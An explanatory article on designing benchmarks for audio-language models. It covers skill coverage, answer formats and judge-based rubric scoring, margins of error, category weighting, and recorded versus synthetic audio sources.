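# Designing Benchmarks for General Audio Understanding: Coverage, Contamination, and Multiple-Choice versus Open-Ended Scoring

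## What an audio benchmark measures and how a score is produced

An audio benchmark is a fixed collection of recordings and questions that researchers use to compare audio-language models, which are language models that accept audio as well as text and answer in text. A question might ask what kind of vehicle went past in a street recording, or which instrument enters after the first chorus of a song. A benchmark has hundreds or thousands of items, each consisting of one or more clips, a question and a reference answer, which is treated as correct. To produce a score, researchers run a model on every item, grade its outputs and average the grades.

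### Audio-language models and general understanding

*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of these models as three parts. An audio encoder converts the waveform into a sequence of vectors, many for each second of sound. A projector, also called an adapter, maps those vectors into the space in which a language model represents words. The language model then processes the audio and the text of the question as one sequence and generates an answer. Developers often reuse existing parts. *MuChoMusic* (Weck, Manco and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of music questions, lists the components of five open models. One of them, Qwen-Audio, combines the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, with the 7-billion-parameter language model Qwen.

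The encoder affects what a benchmark can contain. *Dynamic-SUPERB Phase-2* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 180 speech, music and sound tasks, notes that Whisper handles at most 30 seconds of audio at a time. *MMAR* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of multi-step reasoning questions, told its question writers to keep clips under 30 seconds because most models at the time required it.

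Earlier audio researchers mostly built one system per task. A speech recogniser turns speech into a transcript, and researchers grade it by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. A sound classifier picks a label from a fixed list. In general audio understanding, the question sets the task, so the output has no fixed form. A question may concern the words, the voice, the background, the music or several of these.

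A speech recogniser and a text-only model can together do the job of an audio-language model on some questions. *AudioBench* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which gathers 26 audio datasets into one test, compared four audio-language models with a pipeline in which Whisper transcribes the clip and Llama 3, a text-only model, answers from the transcript. On questions from the English listening section of China's college entrance examination, the pipeline scored 85 out of 100 and the best audio-language model scored 74.5. On identifying a speaker's gender in recordings from the VoxCeleb1 dataset, the pipeline scored 53, close to chance, because a transcript does not preserve the speaker's voice, while Qwen2-Audio-Instruct scored 99. But a model with an audio encoder does not always use it well. On gender questions from a second dataset, IEMOCAP, all five systems scored between 45 and 52.

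These models date from 2023 and 2024, but the division still matters for interpreting a score. *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models* (Yang, Ho and Lee, 2025) describes the distinctive advantage of audio-language models over pipelines as direct access to cues such as emotion, speaker identity and surroundings. A benchmark whose questions depend only on the spoken words does not measure this advantage.

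### One item, two ways to score it

In an item invented for illustration, a 12-second clip has a door opening, footsteps crossing a wooden floor, and a woman saying "Perfect timing" in a flat, clipped voice. The question is how the speaker feels about the person who has just come in. The options are (A) pleased, (B) annoyed, (C) frightened and (D) curious, and the reference answer is B. The words alone suggest A, so a model given only a transcript would probably get it wrong.

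In the multiple-choice version, the model receives the clip, the question, the four options and an instruction to choose one. Suppose it outputs "B". A short program compares the letter with the answer key and records 1 because they match; any other letter would score 0. If the model instead outputs "She sounds irritated", a person would mark it correct, but a program that requires a strict exact match records 0 because the text contains neither the letter B nor the word "annoyed".

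Early models often answered multiple-choice questions in their own words instead of repeating an option. *AIR-Bench* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark that combines multiple-choice and free answers, found that exact matching could identify the chosen option in all of BLSP's answers but in only 48.2% of Qwen-Audio Turbo's, which were often full sentences close in meaning to one of the options. *AIR-Bench* therefore used GPT-4 to do the matching, and GPT-4 assigned every answer to an option.

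The way answers are extracted can have a large effect on the final score. *MMAU* (Sakshi, Tyagi et al., 2024), a benchmark of expert-level questions on speech, sound and music, extracts the chosen option by string matching. It reports 5.2% for the base version of Qwen2-Audio and 49.2% for the instruction-tuned version. Random guessing would score 26%, so the base model's 5.2% reflects the form of its answers more than its ability to understand audio.

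In the open-ended version, the model receives the same clip and question without the options. Suppose it writes: "She is irritated with whoever came in, probably because they are late." There is no letter to match, so a judge, meaning a model that grades another model's answer, compares the text with the reference answer. The judge may give a single overall mark, as in AIR-Bench, where GPT-4 marks free answers from 1 to 10. It may also work through a rubric, a list of criteria for that one item. Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *LongAudioSpan*, a benchmark of recordings from ten minutes to over two hours long, use rubrics and combine the marks as a weighted mean:

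$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_c w_c s_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

Here $s_c$ is the mark for criterion $c$, between 0 and 1, and $w_c$ is its weight, which is 1 for an essential criterion and 0.5 for a supporting one. In LongAudioSpan, some marks also depend on whether the answer places an event at the right time. A rubric for the constructed item could have one essential criterion, that the answer identifies annoyance, and one supporting criterion, that it cites the tone of voice. The answer above earns 1 for the annoyance and 0 for the tone, so its score is (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) / 1.5, or 0.67.

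So a model that detects the annoyance gets full credit on the multiple-choice item and two thirds on the open-ended one. An average of 67 on open-ended items therefore does not mean that 67% of the answers were right. *MMAU-Pro* (Kumar, Sedláček et al., 2025), a harder successor to MMAU, converts a judge's marks from 1 to 5 into percentages to report them alongside multiple-choice accuracies, but this does not make the two kinds of score equivalent.

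### Accuracy, chance level and margin of error

Accuracy is the share of items a model answers correctly. Chance level is the accuracy expected from random guessing. For an item with $k$ options it is $1/k$, or 25% with four options. When the number of options varies, a benchmark's chance level is the average of $1/k$ over its items. Most MMAR questions have four options and a minority have two or three, so the benchmark's chance level is 29.3%. MMAU-Pro, where some questions have ten options, has a chance level of 23.4%.

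The grading rule also affects the score. In one part of LongAudioSpan, three four-option questions about a recording form a chain, and a correct answer earns credit only if every earlier answer in the chain is also correct. Random guessing therefore has an expected score of (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64) / 3, or 10.9%.

Scoring above chance is weak evidence that a model is listening. When Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the ordinary four-option questions from LongAudioSpan without the audio, it answered 40.9% correctly. A text-only baseline like this is a better zero point than chance. The top of the scale is also unclear, since human listeners averaged 82% on a 1,000-question subset of MMAU.

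A score also carries sampling error. The items in a benchmark are a sample of all the questions its authors could have written, and a different sample would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error gives the typical size of that variation. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent items it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error on either side of the score. Take a model that answers 80% of 1,000 items correctly. Its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.0126, or 1.26 percentage points, and the margin is about 2.5 points. The result is compatible with an underlying accuracy anywhere from 77.5% to 82.5%. Because $n$ sits under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many items. With 5,000 items the same 80% carries a margin of 1.1 points.

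Margins grow quickly when researchers break a score down by category. MMAU-Pro has 1,654 questions on sound and seven on clips that mix sound, music and speech. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 42.8% on the mixed clips, which is three right out of seven. The formula gives a margin of roughly 37 points, though the approximation is poor for so few items. The published results list the 42.8% in the same row as the model's 51.9% on sound, both to one decimal place.

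Comparing two models requires a slightly different calculation because both answer the same items, so their scores share much of the same sampling error. Only items that one model got right and the other got wrong affect the difference between the scores. Suppose one model scores 82% and another 80% on the same 1,000 items, with 60 items that only the higher scorer got right and 40 that only the lower scorer got right. The lead is 20 items and its standard error is about √(60 + 40) = 10 items, which gives a margin of just under 2 points. A 2-point lead is therefore barely detectable. Treating the two scores as independent would have given a margin of 3.4 points, and the lead would have fallen within it.

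Ma and colleagues similarly tested whether their results were better than guessing. Their test allowed for items with different numbers of options, and they used a stricter significance threshold because they were making many comparisons. In May 2025, none of the open models they classed as large audio-language models did significantly better than guessing on MMAR, including SALMONN-13B, which scored 33.2%, almost four points above chance.

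The standard error does not capture all the uncertainty in a score. Its formula assumes that items are independent, but questions about the same clip are not. MuChoMusic has 1,187 questions on 644 tracks, so its true margins are probably wider than the formula gives. The standard error also doesn't account for wrong reference answers or for choices made during testing. For example, Sakshi and colleagues tried several prompts for each model and reported the best results, which can only raise scores.

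### The benchmarks

The first broad benchmarks for audio-language models appeared in 2024, and the results in their papers are now out of date. The best audio-language model in the MMAU paper, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 53% on the main test set. According to Huang and colleagues, top accuracy on short-clip benchmarks such as MMAU and MMAR rose from around 50% to over 80% within a year of publication.

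Some audio benchmarks stay in use longer than the models they were first used to test. *AudioRSI* (October 2026), a paper on models that improve their own audio reasoning, still uses test-mini, a 1,000-question subset of MMAU, as its main measure. It also uses MMAR, MMAU-Pro and MMSU, the last of which has 5,000 questions, all on spoken language (Wang, Li and colleagues, *MMSU*, 2025).

| Benchmark | Year | Size | Domains | Typical clip length | Answer format |
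|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 2024 | about 19,000 multiple-choice and 2,000 open-ended items | speech, sound, music | under 1 minute | both |
| AudioBench | 2024 | 26 datasets, over 100,000 items | speech, sound, voice traits | 3–40 seconds; three datasets of long recordings | mostly free answers with a judge; word error rate for transcripts |
| MuChoMusic | 2024 | 1,187 items | music | 10 seconds or 2 minutes | four options |
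| MMAU | 2024 | 10,000 items, 1,000 of them in test-mini | speech, sound, music | 10 seconds | multiple-choice |
| Dynamic-SUPERB Phase-2 | 2024 | 180 tasks | speech, sound, music | 93% of clips up to 30 seconds | labels, numbers or text, depending on the task |
| MMAR | 2025 | 1,000 items | speech, sound, music, mixtures | 20 seconds | two to four options |
| MMSU | 2025 | 5,000 items | speech | 7 seconds | four options |
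| MMAU-Pro | 2025 | 5,305 items, 625 of them open-ended | speech, sound, music, mixtures | 2 minutes on average, up to 10 | both, with up to ten options |
| LongAudioSpan | 2026 | 3,240 items | long real-world recordings in English and Chinese | 50 minutes | both |

Designers of audio benchmarks usually make their decisions in a fairly fixed order. They choose which sounds and skills to cover, obtain the audio, write the questions, and check the reference answers. They then test whether a model can answer without the clip. Next, they choose the answer format and grading method, and look for contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. After release, they watch for saturation, when the benchmark no longer separates the best models, and decide when to renew it.

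## Deciding what the benchmark should cover

A few thousand questions can't cover everything people can do by listening, so designers have to choose which sounds and skills to include and how many questions to give each. The number of questions for each gets less attention than the list of skills, but it affects the final score just as much.

### Three ways to obtain breadth

The quickest way to broad coverage is to pool datasets that other researchers have already labelled. AudioBench, whose datasets fall into eight tasks, and Dynamic-SUPERB Phase-2 both did this. Pooling provides many items, with labels and metrics that specialists already understand. But the benchmark then reflects the priorities of whoever made the datasets, and tasks with different names may test much the same thing. In *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models*, Li, Held and colleagues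 (2025) ran nine systems on 20 speech datasets from AudioBench and AIR-Bench and found that five underlying dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in scores. This is weaker evidence of overlap than it sounds, because nine systems can differ along at most eight independent dimensions whatever the datasets measure, but it is still a reason not to assume that each dataset measures a separate ability.

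Designers can instead list skills and write new questions for each one. MMAU has 27 skills and MMAU-Pro has 49, which Kumar and colleagues divide into perception skills, such as recognising an instrument, and reasoning skills, such as working out the order of events. The main benefit is seeing which skills models are strong or weak in. Kumar and colleagues averaged results over Audio Flamingo 3, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that accuracy was highest on genre and style, general knowledge, and instrument recognition, and lowest on counting and comparing quantities, the order and duration of events, and who speaks when.

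When a benchmark is built from a list of skills, a wrong answer often does not show which skill failed, because many questions need several at once. The length of the list also depends on how finely the designers divide the skills. Huang and colleagues organise LongAudioSpan into only nine dimensions: recognition, localisation in time and counting under perception; interpretation, tracking and summarising under understanding; and causal, relational and logical inference under reasoning. A language model then chooses a specific question to suit each recording. Nine dimensions this broad may well cover as much as 27 narrower skills.

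In their survey of evaluation methods, Yang and colleagues sort existing tests into four areas: auditory awareness and processing; knowledge and reasoning; dialogue; and fairness, safety and trustworthiness. A benchmark can include dozens of skills from one area without covering the others.

To choose the tasks in *SCENEBench*, Iyer, Wang and Koyejo (2026) started with two practical uses of audio understanding. They reviewed research on assistive technology for deaf and hard-of-hearing people and on sound monitoring in factories and laboratories, looking for recurring failures. Systems ignored background sounds such as sirens, lost track of whether a sound was approaching, reduced mixed-language speech to a single language, and missed coughs, sobs and whispers. They turned each failure into a task. They also timed the open models, since a late siren alert is of little use. On the background-sound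 task, DeSTA2 took a median of 15.6 seconds to answer the questions on one clip, compared with 2.3 seconds for Audio Flamingo 3.

Starting from intended uses gives every task a clear purpose and makes the consequences of failure easier to describe, but it narrows coverage. SCENEBench has no music task, and Iyer and colleagues left out full spatial audio and long recordings to keep the benchmark small and easy to reproduce. Much of its audio is synthetic. It also covers industrial uses less well than its motivation suggests, because its environmental sounds come from ESC-50, a general-purpose collection, rather than from recordings of failing machines.

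A skill list is probably the best starting point for a benchmark that claims to be general, because it at least makes omissions visible. A review of uses, like the one behind SCENEBench, can then show which skills deserve more questions.

### Mixtures, multiple clips and spatial hearing

Most real recordings contain several sounds at once, but most benchmark questions are about only one kind of audio. In MMAU-Pro, 4,163 of the 5,305 questions are about speech, sound or music alone, and 191 are about mixtures of them.

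Adding mixed clips to a benchmark doesn't guarantee that its questions depend on the mixture. In *From Sounds to Scenes*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built scenes from three layers: speech, short events such as an alarm, and a continuous background such as traffic. They wrote four-option questions meant to require all three, then replaced individual layers with noise and retested Qwen2.5-Omni.

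| Layers the model could hear | Contextual reasoning | Entity extraction | Role inference | Counterfactual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 62.1% | 61.1% | 51.4% | 65.4% |
| Speech and events | 60.6% | 60.5% | 51.5% | 64.3% |
| Speech only | 57.5% | 53.4% | 49.8% | 55.2% |
| Events and background | 26.1% | 35.8% | 33.6% | 20.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tasks depend on all the layers. The scores support this for speech, but for events on only two of the four tasks. Removing the background lowered scores by at most 1.5 points, and on role inference, which asks who the speakers are to each other, speech alone gave nearly as high a score as the whole scene. A stronger model might make more use of the background, so the result does not prove that the questions fail to test it. But a designer who wants to claim coverage of mixtures should run this kind of removal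 test on each category.

Models also tend to focus on speech and ignore other sounds. In a sample of wrong descriptions of speech with a background sound, Iyer and colleagues found that 75% transcribed the speech and never mentioned the background. A benchmark that only asks "What is the background sound?" would miss this failure because the question directs the model to the background. Iyer and colleagues found the same problem with moving sounds, which they imitated by changing the volume. Qwen2-Audio mentioned the movement in 7% of its general descriptions but scored 57% when asked about it directly. Designers therefore have to decide whether to test if a model notices a sound without being asked about it or if it can identify the sound on request.

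Questions about several clips at once are rarer still. MMAU-Pro has 430 with two clips and 26 with three. Some models accept only one clip, so Kumar and colleagues joined the recordings with two seconds of silence and explained this in the prompt. People scored 79.8% on these questions, and the best model, Ming-Lite-Omni-1.5, scored 37.4%. Five models scored exactly 11.4%, less than half of the 25.2% expected from guessing. Scores that far below chance probably reflect trouble with the input or the answer format, so they are weak evidence about whether the models can compare two sounds.

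Tests of spatial hearing have a similar problem with input. People locate a sound partly by comparing what reaches each ear, so MMAU-Pro uses binaural recordings, which have a separate channel for each ear, for its 325 spatial questions. A model that merges the channels before encoding them loses that information, however well it reasons about space. Human listeners scored 88.2% on these questions, and the best model, Audio Flamingo 2, scored 44.1%. Changes in volume, as in SCENEBench, are a simpler substitute that works with a single channel, but they test only whether a sound seems to approach or recede, not whether it comes from the left or the right.

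### Clip length

Recording length affects which questions a benchmark can include and which models can be tested on it. A ten-second clip leaves little to search through, while an hour-long interview may contain only one relevant remark. Huang and colleagues divided the recordings in LongAudioSpan into three equal groups by duration, so we can see how accuracy varies with length. The table gives accuracy on the 360 ordinary multiple-choice questions in each group.

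| System | 10–30 minutes | 30–60 minutes | Over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 79.2% | 74.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.7% | 74.4% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.6% | 69.2% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni, with thinking | 56.9% | 57.5% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.4, detailed written captions | 83.2% | 80.0% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.4, transcript only | 64.8% | 60.7% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4, question and options only | 41.1% | 41.1% | 40.6% |

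The five closed models averaged 72.6% accuracy on the shortest recordings and 62.8% on the longest. On open-ended questions, their average rubric score fell by a similar amount, from 53.0 to 43.3. Gemini 3 Flash, however, showed no clear change, given that each accuracy has a margin of error of four to five points with 360 questions per group.

The fall may not be only a failure of hearing. GPT-5.4 also lost 11 points when it read transcripts and 6 when it read captions that also described the sounds, so long material is evidently harder even as text. Its score without any material stayed flat, so the questions about longer recordings were not simply harder to guess. The three groups also contain different recordings, and topic or genre may vary with length. A cleaner experiment would be to ask the same question about a short extract and about the full recording it came from.

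Many open models cannot take in a whole recording, so Huang and colleagues gave each one only as much of the beginning as it could handle, between 30 and 80 minutes. Recordings in the longest group average about 90 minutes, so these models never receive an answer that comes near the end. Their scores are therefore a poor measure of how well they understand what they hear, though a fair measure of whether they can serve someone with a two-hour recording. Publishing the cut-off next to the score, as Huang and colleagues do, lets readers distinguish a length limit from poor understanding.

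### Language, musical culture and tone of voice

English dominates existing benchmarks. Yang and colleagues note that major languages, such as English and Mandarin, have reasonable coverage. They add that evaluators have largely neglected languages with little training data, speech that switches between languages, and people with speech disorders such as dysarthria, which affects control of the speech muscles.

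Translating an existing benchmark is an easy way to add languages, but it may not add the coverage a reader expects. *EXAM²* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) translated 998 questions and their answer options from MMAU's test-mini into German, Spanish, Japanese, Malay and Chinese, but kept the original recordings. A Japanese score on EXAM² therefore measures how well a model answers questions written in Japanese about the original audio, not whether it understands Japanese speech.

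The results fit this reading. GPT-4o-audio scored between 73.3% and 74.5% in all six languages, while Phi-4-multimodal, a much smaller model, fell from 65.0% in English to 48.3% in Malay. Wang and colleagues report that models score higher in Western languages than in East Asian ones, and that this is also true of leading closed models. But GPT-4o-audio does not follow this trend in their figures, since it scored slightly higher in both Japanese and Chinese than in German.

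A benchmark meant to cover several spoken languages needs recordings in each of them. LongAudioSpan is half English and half Chinese, and Huang and colleagues found a sizeable gap in performance between the two languages only in the weaker open models. SCENEBench includes mostly English sentences with a stretch of Spanish, Hindi, Portuguese or Mandarin. In 64% of the transcription errors that Iyer and colleagues examined, the model dropped the foreign words and produced fluent English.

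MMAU-Pro includes music from eight cultural groups and counts European traditions separately from Western music. It is one of the few benchmarks to report accuracy by musical culture, and its figures are averaged over five models.

| Musical culture | Questions | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 901 | 57.7% |
| Chinese | 496 | about 64% |
| Indian | 112 | 39.4% |
| European | 54 | 44.9% |
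| African | 21 | 57.6% |
| Other Asian | 16 | 64.4% |
| Latin American | 11 | 46.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 7 | 57.6% |

Kumar and colleagues see scores falling from Western and Chinese music to underrepresented traditions, and suspect a bias in training data. But in their table, the scores for African and Middle Eastern music are within a fraction of a point of the score for Western music, though this means very little with only 21 African and 7 Middle Eastern questions. Some of the published percentages also don't match the question counts. Individual models are listed at 25% and 75% on Middle Eastern music, which is impossible with seven right-or-wrong answers. The Indian scores all fit a total of 66 questions, not 112, perhaps because the analysis excluded open-ended items.

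The low score on Indian music is the best-supported difference. It is 18 points below the score on Western music, while the margin of error for a single model is about 12 points, even with only 66 questions. Nobody matched the questions for difficulty across cultures, so the gap may reflect harder questions instead of less familiar music.

Tone of voice is hard to test in isolation because words often reveal the emotion. Yang and colleagues describe a better design in StyleTalk, a dialogue test in which the words leave the speaker's intention unclear, so a model has to use the voice. MMAU-Pro has 96 questions on vocal delivery. Iyer and colleagues avoided testing emotion, citing ethical concerns about reducing people's feelings to labels, and instead used coughs, laughs, yawns and similar sounds.

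### Category sizes and the overall average

A benchmark can include a category but have too few questions in it to measure performance reliably. MMAU-Pro has only seven questions that mix sound, music and speech, so each answer moves the category score by 14.3 points. Gemma-3n-E4B beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by one question in this category, although Gemini scored almost 20 points higher on the full benchmark.

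The standard-error formula gives a rough minimum size for a category. At an accuracy of 50%, a margin of 10 points either way takes about 96 questions, and a margin of 5 points takes about 384. None of MMAU-Pro's four mixture categories has enough questions for even the wider margin, and only three of its eight musical cultures do. Designers who can't find enough material for a category can merge it with a related one, or publish the questions without reporting a separate percentage for them.

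Category sizes also set the weights in the overall score. If category $c$ has $n_c$ questions and a model's accuracy on it is $a_c$, the usual average over all questions is

$$\text{overall accuracy} = \frac{\sum_c n_c a_c}{\sum_c n_c}$$

so a category with ten times as many questions counts ten times as much. Sound and music together make up 62% of MMAU-Pro's questions, and the three-way mixtures make up 0.1%. A model could fail every one of those mixtures without a visible effect on its average.

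The weights can decide which model comes first. SCENEBench's multiple-choice task on vocal sounds has 4,006 clips in five very unequal categories.

| Category | Clips | Audio Flamingo 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cry | 1,791 | 90.7% | 72.1% |
| Laugh | 1,133 | 98.0% | 87.6% |
| Cough | 632 | 95.6% | 91.5% |
| Sneeze | 236 | 94.9% | 71.6% |
| Yawn | 214 | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Average over clips | | 88.9% | 80.4% |
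| Average over categories | | 75.8% | 82.1% |

Audio Flamingo 3 leads by 8.5 points if every clip counts equally, but trails by 6.3 if every category counts equally. It failed on every yawn, but yawns are only 5% of the clips. The ranking also reverses on MMAU-Pro, where Ming-Lite-Omni-1.5 leads Kimi-Audio 47.4% to 46.6% in the published average but trails 42.9% to 44.7% if the twelve reported categories count equally.

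There is no single correct way to average scores across categories. Weighting categories equally can give a handful of questions a lot of influence, which would be a bad idea for MMAU-Pro's seven mixtures. Weighting by question count is more stable, but the counts often reflect which recordings were easy to find. If the benchmark has an intended use, its designers can set the weights by how often each kind of sound occurs there, or by how much harm a mistake would do. Otherwise, they should at least publish the category scores and check whether the ranking changes under different weights.

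### Whether broad scores predict usefulness

Broad coverage would matter less if every reasonable benchmark identified the models that people find most useful. Li and colleagues tested this for voice assistants. They asked 484 people in the United States who had used chatbots before to say whatever they would expect to ask a voice assistant. Each person received text answers from two anonymous systems and chose the better one or declared a tie. The study collected 7,500 votes, 500 for each of the 15 pairs among six systems: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2-Audio, Typhoon, DiVA, and a pipeline of Whisper and Llama 3 like the one in the AudioBench comparison.

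To turn the votes into a ranking, Li and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ and sets the probability that users prefer $i$ to $j$ at

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}$$

They then compared users' preferences with scores on the 20 speech datasets. No dataset had a Spearman rank correlation with preference above 0.49 or a Kendall correlation above 0.33, where 1 means identical rankings. For popular text benchmarks, they cite correlations above 0.8. A regression on the benchmark scores explained 30% of the variation in preferences. Only two datasets had a significant positive association. One asks questions about speech that can be answered from a transcript, and the other tests guessing a speaker's age. All the models did worse than chance at guessing age, so that association is unlikely to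 reflect a useful ability.

Users liked the pipeline best, even though GPT-4o had the strongest benchmark results. This seems to be because few of their requests required understanding more than the words. In a sample of 100 recordings, half were requests for knowledge, such as "What is galaxy?", and most of the rest were requests for advice, casual chat or simple tasks. When participants explained their votes, they most often mentioned how detailed (31%) and how helpful (24%) the answer was.

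The study is good evidence that skill at detecting age, accent or sarcasm adds little to a short exchange with a voice assistant. It is much weaker evidence about general audio understanding, because the 20 datasets contain only speech tasks and the participants were not trying to analyse music or identify sounds. With only six systems, Spearman's correlation also has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so a value of 0.49 is compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong one. Li and colleagues add that single questions with written answers may put GPT-4o and Gemini at a disadvantage, because their developers designed them for longer interactions.

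A later study, *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), found closer agreement, using 776 ratings from ten-minute spoken conversations with seven models. The conversations included open chat, goal-directed dialogue and requests that required tool use. Scores on a full set of benchmarks correlated with user satisfaction at 0.85, as did scores on small subsets selected from it. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' lower correlations, which were for single datasets and came from shorter, less varied conversations. The 0.85 figure is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.98 if it compares average scores for the seven models.

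The researchers then fitted a regression to predict satisfaction from the selected items, and the correlation rose to 0.978. In effect, the regression weights items by what users valued instead of by the number of questions in each category. A close fit is easy to achieve with so few models, so the new weights need testing on models not used in the fitting. The weights also apply only to voice assistants, so a benchmark for factory monitoring or music cataloguing would need ratings from people who do that work.

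## Choosing between recorded, reused and synthetic audio

Benchmark designers can get audio in four ways. They can collect new recordings, by commissioning them or taking them from online videos, films and broadcasts. They can reuse clips from research corpora, which other researchers have already labelled. They can mix or edit real recordings, for example by laying a siren under a conversation. Or they can generate speech or sounds with a model.

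| Source | Certainty of the answer | Realism | Cost | Licence and consent | Risk of leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New recordings | Depends on people listening and agreeing | Highest | High if commissioned, lower if found online | Simple if speakers agree beforehand, difficult for films and online videos | Low if unpublished, unknown if public |
| Reused clips | Depends on the existing labels | Varies with the corpus | Low | Usually documented, sometimes restrictive | High |
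| Mixed or edited recordings | High for the edit itself | Partial | Low per item, plus listening checks | Same limits as the original recordings | Moderate, since the edit is new |
| Generated audio | High for the script, lower for how it sounds | Often lowest | Low per item, plus listening checks | Depends on the generator's terms and on any cloned speaker | Low for the audio, but the text may have leaked |

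The main trade-off is between realism and certainty about the answer. In a street recording, someone has to listen and decide how many times a horn sounds. A designer who adds the horns knows the exact number, but has to show that the result still sounds like a street. Most benchmarks combine several sources, so designers can make this choice separately for each category of question.

### Recordings from the world

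Kumar and colleagues describe the audio in MMAU-Pro as coming from the wild instead of from existing datasets, except for the spatial questions, but their detailed list of sources is more mixed. The everyday sounds come from YouTube videos and Adobe's library of sound effects. The speech comes from soaps, reality shows, films, podcasts, YouTube Shorts and a dataset called CASPER. For the spatial questions, they reused EasyCom, a corpus of multi-channel recordings made in noisy surroundings, and added some online videos.

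Two groups of questions in MMAU-Pro use synthetic speech. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o's speech generator to voice 94 science and mathematics questions from question banks for the JEE, India's engineering entrance examination. For 87 instruction-following questions, they generated spoken instructions with Chatterbox, an open speech generator, and combined them with clips from the original MMAU. Reusing MMAU clips conflicts with the aim of avoiding leaked audio, but it probably matters little here because a program checks only whether the answer obeys the instruction, such as a limit on its length.

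Reading written questions aloud lets designers compare results on the spoken and written versions. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 31.9% on the spoken science questions, while the text-only model it is based on scored 36.2% on the written ones. Kumar and colleagues discuss what the audio model might have lost in training, but the gap is only four questions out of 94.

Audio taken from existing media is sometimes acted or edited. Soap opera actors perform their emotions, and editors add effects and music afterwards. A film clip is a fair test for a model that will caption films, but a weaker one for a model that will process phone calls. A public video may also be in a model's training data, even if the question about it is new.

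Permission is harder to settle for found recordings. Huang and colleagues release LongAudioSpan's questions and edits under a non-commercial licence, but each recording's creator keeps the copyright, and anyone who downloads the audio agrees not to pass it on. Some benchmarks distribute only links to online videos, so the test set shrinks as people delete the videos.

Commissioned recordings avoid most of these problems but cost more. For *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025), 47 people recorded 452 conversations with audio models, about 15 hours of speech. They worked from a rough plan instead of a script, so the recordings contain pauses, rambling and changes of mind. Each conversation then went through three stages of review. This is a lot of work for 452 test items, though the designers can settle consent and release terms before recording.

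### Edits that fix the answer

Iyer and colleagues built three of SCENEBench's four tasks by altering or generating audio. For background sounds, they laid 2,000 clips from ESC-50 under lines of dialogue from the DailyTalk corpus, using a higher and a lower voice to make 4,000 items. For movement, they made three versions of each of 2,000 clips, in which the volume rose from 10% to 100%, fell from 100% to 10%, or swung between 20% and 100% four times. For mixed-language speech, they machine-translated about 30% of a line, kept the result if translating it back closely matched the original, and generated the speech with ElevenLabs. They used synthetic speech for this task because good recordings of people switching between the task's languages are scarce.

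Designers can make thousands of items with definite answers this way with little effort. But those answers reflect what the designer did to the file, which may differ from what a listener hears. The background sounds kept their original volume, so the speech may drown out some of them. A change in volume also doesn't necessarily sound like movement, because a real siren changes in pitch as it passes, and the rest of the street doesn't fade with it. In a quarter of the wrong answers that Iyer and colleagues examined for this task, the model labeled a swinging sound as a change in volume. This describes the edit accurately, and the general prompt even includes an instruction to report changes in volume, but the answer key counts only movement as correct.

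Huang and colleagues took more precautions with the planted sounds in LongAudioSpan. They made an edited copy of each of their 360 recordings, with one kind of edit at one to three places:

- **Addition:** They inserted a sound from one of 62 categories, such as an alarm or an animal call, which they generated with Stable Audio 3. They excluded any category that could already occur in the recording, so that a listener could not confuse a planted bark with a real one.
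- **Deletion:** They silenced a passage, or muffled it until nobody could make out the words.
- **Modification:** They made a passage 8 to 12 decibels louder or quieter, or changed its speed by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

The edits were placed over speech and away from the start and end of the recording. Reviewers then listened to each edit to confirm that it was audible and distinct from the real events around it.

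The edit directly determines the answer to only the first of the three questions about each recording, which asks how often the edit occurs and where a particular occurrence falls. The other two ask what the speakers are discussing at that point and how it relates to the rest of the recording. A language model wrote the options for these two from a detailed caption, so they depend on the caption and on human review. Planted sounds therefore give a reliable answer key for counting and timing, but not for meaning. A model that gets the first question wrong receives no credit for the other two, so the question with the most certain answer also has the most effect on the score.

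Designers can also compose whole scenes. Zhang and colleagues did this for the layered scenes described earlier, because natural recordings rarely come with timings or a known relationship between speech and other sounds. GPT-4o wrote a script for each scene, the text-to-speech model Zonos generated the speech, and a search program found real background sounds and events whose written descriptions matched the script. The answers are based on the script, so if a clip labelled as a generator sounds more like a fan, the answer is wrong unless a reviewer notices. Zhang and colleagues had people check the mixes, but they acknowledge that events sometimes follow speech too quickly because they fitted each scene into 30 seconds.

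A more realistic method is to copy the structure of real scenes. *MixCards* (Sridhar, Kim et al., 2026) started from AudioSet recordings, which are YouTube clips with labelled start and end times for each sound. It replaced every sound with a similar one from another collection, keeping the original timing and the relative loudness of speech, music and effects. Unlike the AudioSet recordings, the resulting audio could be distributed. The 4,884 scenes were closer to real YouTube audio than random mixtures were. However, the method needs heavy filtering, and *MixCards* kept only 32% of the speech it converted to new voices.

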